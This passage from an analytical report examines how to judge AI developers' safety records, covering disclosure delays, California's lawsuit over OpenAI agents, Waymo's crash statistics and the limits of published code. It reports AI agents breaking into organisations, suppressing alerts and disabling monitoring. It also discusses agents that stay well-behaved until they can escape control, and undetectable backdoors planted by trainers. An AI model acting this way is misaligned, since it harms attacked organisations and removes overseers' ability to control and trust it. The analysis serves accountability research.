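| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026, up to about four months later | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents posted on DSEwiki | Spring 2026 | 4 September 2026, months later | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026, three days after it ended | Hugging Face |

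Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack it suffered, and this was by far the fastest disclosure. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July. CNA reports that OpenAI also acknowledged a recent intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it. The Indian Express reports that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, disclosed similar incidents months late.

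A delay can mean that a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to tell anyone. OpenAI said it had observed its six cases in the past six months, so it may have discovered the October case long after it happened. In the wiki case, the company was slow to disclose the incident. Slow discovery suggests poor monitoring, and a company that discloses slowly gives readers reason to put less weight on its silence. Readers can't tell which happened from a report that gives only the dates of the event and of publication.

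Disclosure delays make safety records look better than they should, especially for new models. Suppose a developer has one incident a month and discloses each one five months later. On 31 December, the public record for that year would show only seven of the 12 incidents. A model released in August would have none on its record, although it might already have had five. Developers now often replace their leading models within months, so many customers will have moved to a model's successor by the time its record is reasonably complete.

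### Estimating what is missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method to count animals, for example by marking some fish, releasing them and later checking how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose a developer lists 40 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and five appear on both lists. The developer listed a quarter of the incidents the researchers found, which suggests that its list contains about a quarter of all incidents. The estimated total is then 40 × 20 / 5, or 160.

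The estimate assumes that each list is a fair sample and that neither affects the other. Neither assumption holds for AI incidents, because outsiders can rarely see events inside a developer's network, and developers sometimes disclose an incident because outsiders have found it. These disclosures increase the overlap between the lists and make the record seem more complete than it is. The method is therefore most useful for incidents that leave traces on other people's computers, and only if each list records who found the incident first.

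Both lists must also count incidents the same way. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, several if investigators count each system the agents broke into, or about 700 if they count each agent. A developer that groups related events will report a lower number than one that lists them separately, even if both are honest.

### California's suit against OpenAI

All these difficulties affect the largest count of incidents in OpenAI's record. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly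 and more than outside researchers have found.

The complaint also alleges that agents gained access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information and to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay money. No court has tested any of the allegations.

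OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure framework, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. In these statements, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the number 80.

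Even if the number is right, it is hard to interpret. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes Bonta's office describing the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". Losing control of an agent is not necessarily a cyber incident, since an agent could ignore an instruction to stop without attacking anyone. The count also lacks a measure of exposure, such as the number of test runs. Eighty cases in 100,000 test runs would be a rate of 0.08%, while 80 in 100 million would be 0.00008%. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

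Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would be no easier. Another developer that reported ten such cases might have safer agents, or it might run fewer tests or monitor its agents less closely. The allegation is better evidence about OpenAI's disclosure than about how safe its models are compared with others. If OpenAI did give the state a much higher number than it gave the public, its published reports probably leave out a lot.

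The suit also shows that a company's candour can be used against it. NPR notes that the complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies may decide it is safer to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and obstructing his investigation, so staying silent is risky too.

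American aviation has a partial solution to this conflict. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI could collect more reports of near misses without protecting a developer that deliberately ran dangerous tests. But it would not help buyers compare companies, because the reports would have to stay anonymous.

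### Records of keeping promises

A developer's record of keeping its promises matters because outsiders often have to rely on what it says it will do. This record may also seem easier to compile than a record of incidents, which are so hard to count. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and protect the weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

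The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic was second with 80%, and Apple was last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The results section gives the average for model weights as 22.9%, but the individual scores it lists are too low to produce that figure.

A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Companies have good reasons not to publish some of this evidence, such as details of their defences against thieves. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that don't make such models passed automatically. The commitments were also vague, and the two researchers who separately scored every answer initially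 agreed on only 76% of them.

Some kept promises are weak evidence that a company is careful. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know. A careless company would be about as likely to keep that promise as a careful one. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Such a programme costs money and attracts few customers, so this is stronger evidence of care, although other companies may have had one without publishing anything about it.

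The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a broader range of safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The panel's judgements are useful because the experts could consider how good a policy was as well as whether it existed. But companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Neither of these two indicators measures safety directly, though together they probably had little effect on the overall grades.

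Late disclosure was a larger problem. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then, Anthropic's models had begun breaking into outside organisations and OpenAI's agents had posted on the German wiki, but neither company had told the public. The grades could not reflect either episode, even though major safety incidents were one of the indicators. A score based on public evidence will tend to favour companies that wait longest to disclose their incidents.

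### Anthropic's pause pledge

The same index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's change attracted particular attention because the promise had been central to its safety policy since 2023. The company had committed to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment from the policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

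Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. The careful developer would also lose the ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic added that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had not acted as quickly as it had hoped. In the new policy, Anthropic promised regular risk reports, which have since given METR and others something specific to check.

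This argument has some merit, because a pause helps only if it reduces the total danger, and one company's pause might not. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise in 2023, and people relied on the promise because it seemed to bind the company even when stopping would be expensive. The index's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost".

The decision is only moderate evidence about Anthropic's intentions, because a careful company that believed pausing alone would do harm might have made the same change. It is stronger evidence about how much weight to give similar promises from any developer. A company can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it before it has to act, and an auditor who compares its conduct with its current policy would find nothing wrong.

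The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check. Under the old policy, they could ask whether Anthropic had the safeguards it said it needed. Now they would also have to know how far Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, and much of the evidence for that is in unreleased models at several companies.

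## What a record without serious failures can prove

Even a complete and honest record with no serious failures would prove less than most people expect, because serious failures can be rare even in fairly dangerous systems. The 3/n rule for tests also applies to real use. After n miles, hours or tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that the worst kinds of failure are rare enough, n has to be very large.

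### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how large for driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, 3/n must be no higher than this rate, so

n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

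Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still often fail the test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only about a 22% chance of having none.

Stronger claims require far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if the rate were similar to that of human drivers. If driverless cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. Human driving also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so cars that match today's drivers may not match those of ten years from now.

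Counting more common events reduces the number of miles needed. Driverless cars would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that their rate of reported injuries is no worse than that of human drivers. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. By his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, about 1 million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016) added in the same discussion that the cars must meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, and meet them equally often.

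### Even odds of lasting as long again

An upper limit on the failure rate doesn't give a buyer the probability that the system will keep working. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini calculated that probability for software that has never failed.

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). An observer who knows nothing about the software might start with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that failure rate would have had a clean record. Over all values of λ from zero upwards, these weights add up to 1/t₀. Dividing by this total gives the observer's new beliefs about the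 rate:

p(λ) = t₀ e^(−λt₀)

The chance of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

∫ e^(−λt) × t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Judged on its record alone, software that has run for some time without failing has even odds of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. One copy of the software would have to run for more than 100,000 years without failing before its record alone gave it even odds of lasting another billion hours.

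Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic because it puts a lot of weight on very high failure rates, whereas engineers usually have some reason to think their product works. But a more favourable prior makes the clean record matter less. In one of their examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The observer had to believe before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

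*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by someone who co-wrote a later reply to Kalra and Paddock, makes a similar point. Nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. Even so, strong claims remain hard to prove, according to the post.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis probably have the best track record of any widely used AI system. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo's miles were not free of deaths.

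The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. Two of them seem to fall within the period and places that Waymo's figures cover: a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a car hit an empty Waymo, and a motorcycle crash in Arizona later that year. Two deaths in 271 million miles are compatible with a rate of up to about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national rate in 2013, but also with a much lower one. Waymo accepts that it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths statistically.

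The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. The table uses Waymo's published figures to work out how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals are approximate and assume the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
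| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), using data from 56.7 million miles. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by insurers, reported a smaller reduction of 68%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

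The two results are compatible because the institute counted a broader range of crashes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). Some minor crashes are harder for a careful driver to avoid than serious ones. Waymo had reported 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 by early October, and its car was stopped in 82 of them.

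Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 69 to 219. But its cars also drove much more, and Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that its crash rate per mile fell.

### Disputes over the human baseline

Human drivers do not report all their crashes, so Waymo has to estimate the human crash rate it compares itself with. Based on a national estimate, it assumes that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries, and it raises the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

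Location matters more, since human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its taxis drive, down to parts of each city. It lacks the data to do the same for time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the taxis use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is therefore weak evidence about how the cars would do on an icy country road.

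Critics can also make mistakes that favour human drivers, such as counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved. In 2022 American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles in crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would understate the human rate by about 40%.

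The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive person choosing between driving and taking a Waymo would want a comparison with similar drivers, but nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re comes closer by also comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving recent car models. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Better cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the recent-model group still includes drunk drivers.

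*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage data. The mix cannot show how often either group crashes, but the findings are consistent with Waymo's comparison, in which crashes at intersections fell the most.

These disputes are more about how much safer Waymo is than whether it is safer. An 82% reduction would disappear only if the estimated human crash rate were more than five times the true rate. The record supports a strong claim about injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, but it doesn't yet support a firm claim about deaths.

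### Why general-purpose models fit this method less well

Waymo's record is informative partly because a mile of driving is a clear unit of exposure, the law requires companies to report crashes, and a serious crash is hard to miss. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, lack most of these advantages.

New versions make a safety record harder to interpret. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too few for firm conclusions. This works if each release is about as safe as the last. Suppose an AI developer releases 12 versions, and each completes 100 million tasks without a serious failure. The combined record gives an upper limit of 2.5 serious failures per billion tasks, but the latest version's record alone gives a limit of 30 per billion.

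The stricter limit is safer when versions differ a lot, as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulated trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount.

People also keep finding new uses for these models. A model that has answered a billion questions safely may never have had control of a bank account. The relevant count is how often the model could have caused the harm in question. If only 1,000 of a billion tasks gave it a chance to disable a safety monitor, a clean record supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate per opportunity, not three in a billion. Developers rarely publish how many such opportunities there were.

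The worst harms are so rare that even a record of all AI use may provide little evidence about them. Suppose the world uses advanced AI for five years without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year. With a flat prior, the chance of getting through the next ten years would be only one in three. People know more about AI than a flat prior assumes, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that confidence about catastrophes has to come mostly from other evidence. There is also only one world to observe, so we can't build up the record faster the way a car company can by running more cars.

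A constant failure rate can cause more harm as models grow more capable. An agent that ignores its instructions might leave unwanted posts on a website, while a more capable one that ignores them just as often might break into a hospital's network. If each new version fails half as often but each failure does ten times as much damage, then with every version the failure record improves while the expected harm per task rises fivefold.

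### Systems that behave well until something changes

The calculations so far have assumed that a dangerous system could fail at any time, but some dangerous systems might behave well until a particular condition arises. For example, an AI agent might try to escape its developer's control only once it had access to enough computers to succeed, and behave exactly like a safe agent until then.

If both agents are certain to have a clean record before the condition arises, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the record is no evidence against this kind of danger. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the agent was safe should still put it at 50% after ten years or ten billion tasks.

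A system can fail after a long clean record without having planned to. According to Littlewood and Strigini, American telephone switches were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. Software often fails because of a combination of events that nobody thought to test, and it may work perfectly until that combination occurs. A system that plans its failure is more dangerous, because it can choose the moment when failing would do the most damage.

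In practice, nobody knows whether a dangerous system would wait. Let q be the probability that it would, and let m be the average number of serious failures that a dangerous system that doesn't wait would have had over the period of the record. If safe systems never fail, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is

1 / (q + (1 − q) e^(−m))

| Average failures if the system doesn't wait (m) | No dangerous systems wait | 10% wait | 50% wait | All wait |
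|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

However long a clean record gets, it can multiply the odds that a system is safe by at most 1/q, where q is the share of dangerous systems that would wait before causing harm. If that share is one in ten, the limit is ten. Most of the increase comes early, so a developer's second billion safe tasks add very little evidence. Test results are limited in a similar way when models can recognise tests.

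People therefore disagree mainly about the value of q. Those who think current AI systems lack lasting goals will put it near zero and find long records reassuring, while those who expect capable models to hide bad aims will put it higher. The track record cannot settle this, because both sides expect the same record until the condition arises. Researchers can deliberately build models with backdoors, which shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

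### What a clean record can still show

Despite these problems, a clean record is good evidence against failures that a system would already have had many chances to show. These probably include most of the everyday errors that hospitals and businesses worry about. With some further assumptions, developers can also learn about rarer dangers from the record.

One way to estimate the rate of serious failures is to count near misses and minor failures, much as Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. This assumes that minor and serious failures occur in a roughly stable ratio, which we can check against Waymo's figures. In the human benchmark, about 5.7% of injury crashes are serious. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but there were three. The method overestimated serious crashes here, and it could underestimate serious failures in another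 system.

When a monitor blocks an AI agent's attempt to get around it, the attempt is a useful near miss because it shows what the agent would have done. An absence of near misses is less informative if the agent can tell which attempts would fail, because an agent that waits for a good opportunity would produce few near misses before a serious failure.

Staged deployment lets some of the conditions that could cause a serious failure arise while the stakes are still low. Waymo starts with a specialist in the car, then carries only its own employees without one, and then opens the service to the public. A developer could similarly let an AI agent read files, then edit copies of them, and only later change live systems.

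A clean record at one stage is evidence of safety at the next only if the dangerous behaviour would already have appeared. An agent that waits to misbehave until it controls live systems would pass every earlier stage. Stages therefore work best when each closely resembles the next and failures at each can be detected and reversed. A developer that moves a system straight from a chat window to full control of a data centre loses most of the benefit of testing in stages.

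Records of earlier versions can help too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. If every use has the same independent chance of success, and nothing else is known about that chance, the probability that the next one succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five safe versions, the probability that the sixth is safe is 6/7, or about 86%. This is useful evidence, but a one-in-seven chance of an unsafe model is far too high if the model could cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini think even these assumptions are probably optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the earlier versions were actually safe, not just that nobody found a serious failure before the developer replaced them.

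Small changes between versions make the old record more relevant, especially if each version stays in use long enough to build up its own record. A cautious buyer might discount the older data, for example by counting ten tasks on the previous version as one on the new version. A billion safe tasks on the old model would then count as 100 million and give an upper limit of 30 failures per billion. Choosing the discount takes judgement, but a developer could test its choice by checking how well each version's rate of minor failures had predicted the next version's.

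## Why published code reveals little about an AI system's behaviour

Developers can also publish parts of an AI system so that outsiders can examine it without relying on an auditor or waiting for a track record. How much outsiders learn depends on which parts the developer publishes, and the code is usually the least informative.

### What a release may contain

A full release would include the code that runs the finished model (inference code), the code that trained it, the weights and the training data. It would also include the system instructions (standing text on how the model should behave) and safeguards such as filters and monitors.

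| Part | What a reader can learn from it | What stays unknown without other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Which tools the system can use and where it sends data | How the model will respond |
| Training code | The method and the goal of training | What the model learned |
| Weights | How the model responds to any input a tester tries | How the finished product behaves, filters included |
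| Training data | Whether the data contain private records or test questions | Which patterns the model picked up |
| System instructions | What the developer tells the model to do | Whether the model obeys |
| Safeguards | What the developer tries to block | How often harmful requests get through |

Stanford HAI's *Open weight models aren't enough* points out that a developer can describe its model as "open" even if it publishes the weights but not the training code or data. Most well-known "open" models, including those from DeepSeek and Qwen, are open-weight in this sense. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, also release the training data and code.

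Published code is good evidence about the ordinary software around a model. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that users of models with an unclear history might not know whether the system sends their data back to its maker. Published code can help them find out. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, looked through the code of the coding agent Grok Build and found remnants of a function that used to upload users' material to Google's cloud but appeared to be disabled.

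System instructions are easier to read than code, but they don't determine what the model does. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, publishes instructions for its chatbot Grok. In July 2025 these included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, which few people would have predicted from that instruction. The company later blamed a separate software change.

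### A short program and billions of numbers

The code that runs a language model can be short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a program of about 700 lines that runs Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest of which has about 7 billion numbers, called weights. The program multiplies and adds these numbers in a fixed order, and their values determine the output.

A much smaller model works the same way. Suppose a bank publishes a program that scores loan applicants:

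score = a × income − b × debt + c × age

The program approves anyone with a score above 100. A reader of the code can see that age is an input, but not whether it affects the score. The same code can run a model in which c is 0 and age has no effect, or one in which c is −2 and each extra year lowers an applicant's score by two points.

If the bank also published a, b and c, anyone could work out how it treats age. But publishing 7 billion weights doesn't help readers in the same way, because no single weight stands for anything as simple as age. Researchers can search a model's internal computations for hidden aims, but their methods often failed in the auditing games described earlier.

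A safe model and a dangerous one can run on identical code, so the code provides almost no evidence about any danger that lies in the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, trained hidden flaws into their test models, which changed the weights, so someone who read only the inference code would have found nothing wrong.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even for ordinary software, analysing code can reveal only so much. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

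No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print the word "attack". Suppose one could. For any program P that prints nothing, we could write a new program that runs P and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible in general.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. In 2009, for example, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. A checker can also be reliable if it can return "don't know", and engineers can write programs in a restricted style that makes them easier to check.

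Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a single model of fixed size either. Such a model always finishes computing its next word and accepts a finite number of inputs, so in principle someone could try them all, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^470 inputs that are 100 items long.

Mathematical shortcuts can check a network without trying every input, but so far they work best on small networks. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that even simple questions about a common type of neural network belong to a class of problems with no known fast general solution. They still proved some safety properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, but each network had only 300 basic computing units. Today's language models are therefore hard to check this way mainly because of their size, though better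 methods might make it easier.

### Accountability without source code

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary to hold the users of automated decisions to account. It is not sufficient because code is hard to analyse and its results can depend on data and chance. Suppose a government publishes the program for a visa lottery. Everyone can see that the program picks winners at random, but not whether an official ran it repeatedly until a friend won.

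Checking a decision does not require publishing the code. Before a lottery, for example, a government could commit to a program and a method of drawing random numbers, using cryptography to stop anyone changing them unnoticed. Afterwards it could prove that it had followed that procedure, without revealing the program to the public.

This would prevent one kind of cheating, but a consistently applied rule can still be unfair. A bank could prove that it used the same scoring rule for every applicant even if the rule penalised people for their age. Someone still has to decide which properties to prove, and outsiders may need to see the rule to know which proofs to ask for. Kroll and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger as a case against relying on published code alone than as a reason to keep the code secret.

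Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, also argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, not inherently mysterious. He has a point, because a developer that cannot explain individual weights can still explain what it built the system for, how it tested it and why it thought the results were good enough. But someone else has to check these explanations, because they are the developer's own claims.

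### Untrusted tools and untrusted trainers

Readers of published code also rely on the tools that turn it into a running program. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, described how to corrupt a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into instructions for a computer. The corrupted compiler adds a secret way in whenever it translates the login program. It also recognises its own source code and adds the corruption to any new compiler it produces, so the attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the source code without removing the corruption.

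Someone who read the source code of both the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong. Thompson suggested it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler demonstrated a partial technical remedy, which is to translate a compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This can expose the corruption as long as the second compiler doesn't contain the same attack.

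Training a model, like compiling a program, turns readable material into something people can't easily read. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest trainer could hide. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. The company can then sell this trick to applicants.

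Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can see:

- If the bank can only send inputs and read outputs, a dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any model that sorts inputs into categories. No practical test could find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that digital signatures, which already protect much of the internet, are secure.
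- If the bank can see the weights and training data, undetectable backdoors are still possible for certain simple models. The trainer follows the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer program to solve. For one kind of model, the problem is closely related to those behind some modern encryption.

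The second result is more worrying for people who rely on published weights, because even a full inspection of the models it covers would provide almost no evidence about whether they contain a backdoor (a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1). But Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this result for modern language models trained in the usual way, or show that any developer has planted such a backdoor.

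Some possible remedies don't require finding the backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the company trained the model correctly, though such proofs take much more computing than the training itself. Training the model a little further is not a reliable remedy, because backdoors based on digital signatures can be built to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the bank knows roughly how large a change to the input triggers it.

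A later paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), describes a limit on attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

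The defender must first get examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The result also doesn't cover a trainer who chooses the random numbers or edits the weights directly, so it is more reassuring about outsiders who slip bad examples into a developer's data than about a dishonest developer.

### Open code that nobody reads

Outsiders can find flaws in published code only if they look for them. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts internet traffic, contained a bug called Heartbleed from early 2012 until April 2014. A missing check on the length of a message let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The bug affected roughly half a million trusted websites. The code was public the whole time, but OpenSSL had only a handful of people working on it and very little money.

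Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools, and became one of the project's maintainers. In 2024 they added a backdoor that would have given them control of many Linux computers. Most of it was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged versions people downloaded but not in the public code repository, so even someone who read the repository carefully would have missed it.

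Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after its release because computer logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Open code helped him trace the delay to its cause, but he first noticed the problem in the system's behaviour.

A lack of known flaws in published code is weaker evidence that the code is sound when few people have read it. Suppose a careful reader would find a serious flaw 80% of the time. If every project has such a reader, a sound project is five times as likely as a flawed one to have no known flaws (1/0.2). If only one project in ten has such a reader, 92% of flawed projects will have no known flaws, and the ratio falls to about 1.09. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on who has read the code and how carefully, as well as on whether the code is public.

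AI may make careful reading of code more common. Willison used an AI coding tool to search Grok Build's code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports using Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references between files, and then having people check every claim about the code. Such tools make ordinary software easier to read, but they don't make a model's weights readable.

### Whether transparency helps people catch errors

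People don't necessarily catch a model's mistakes even when they can see exactly how it works. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with about 3,800 people, described in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, by a fixed amount and added the results.

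The experiments varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its internals or only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every version. The researchers measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how closely they followed its predictions and whether they noticed its errors.

Participants who saw the internals of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But the researchers did not find that these participants followed its advice more closely, and seeing the internals made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as a badly wrong price for an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment's odd features.

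The participants in these experiments were ordinary people doing a short task, so specialists with weeks to study a model might benefit more from seeing its internals. But the models were far easier to understand than any modern AI system. The experiments therefore give little reason to think a hospital's doctors would catch more errors if the developer showed them how its diagnostic model works. A warning when a patient is unlike those in the training data might help them more.

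### X's recommendation code

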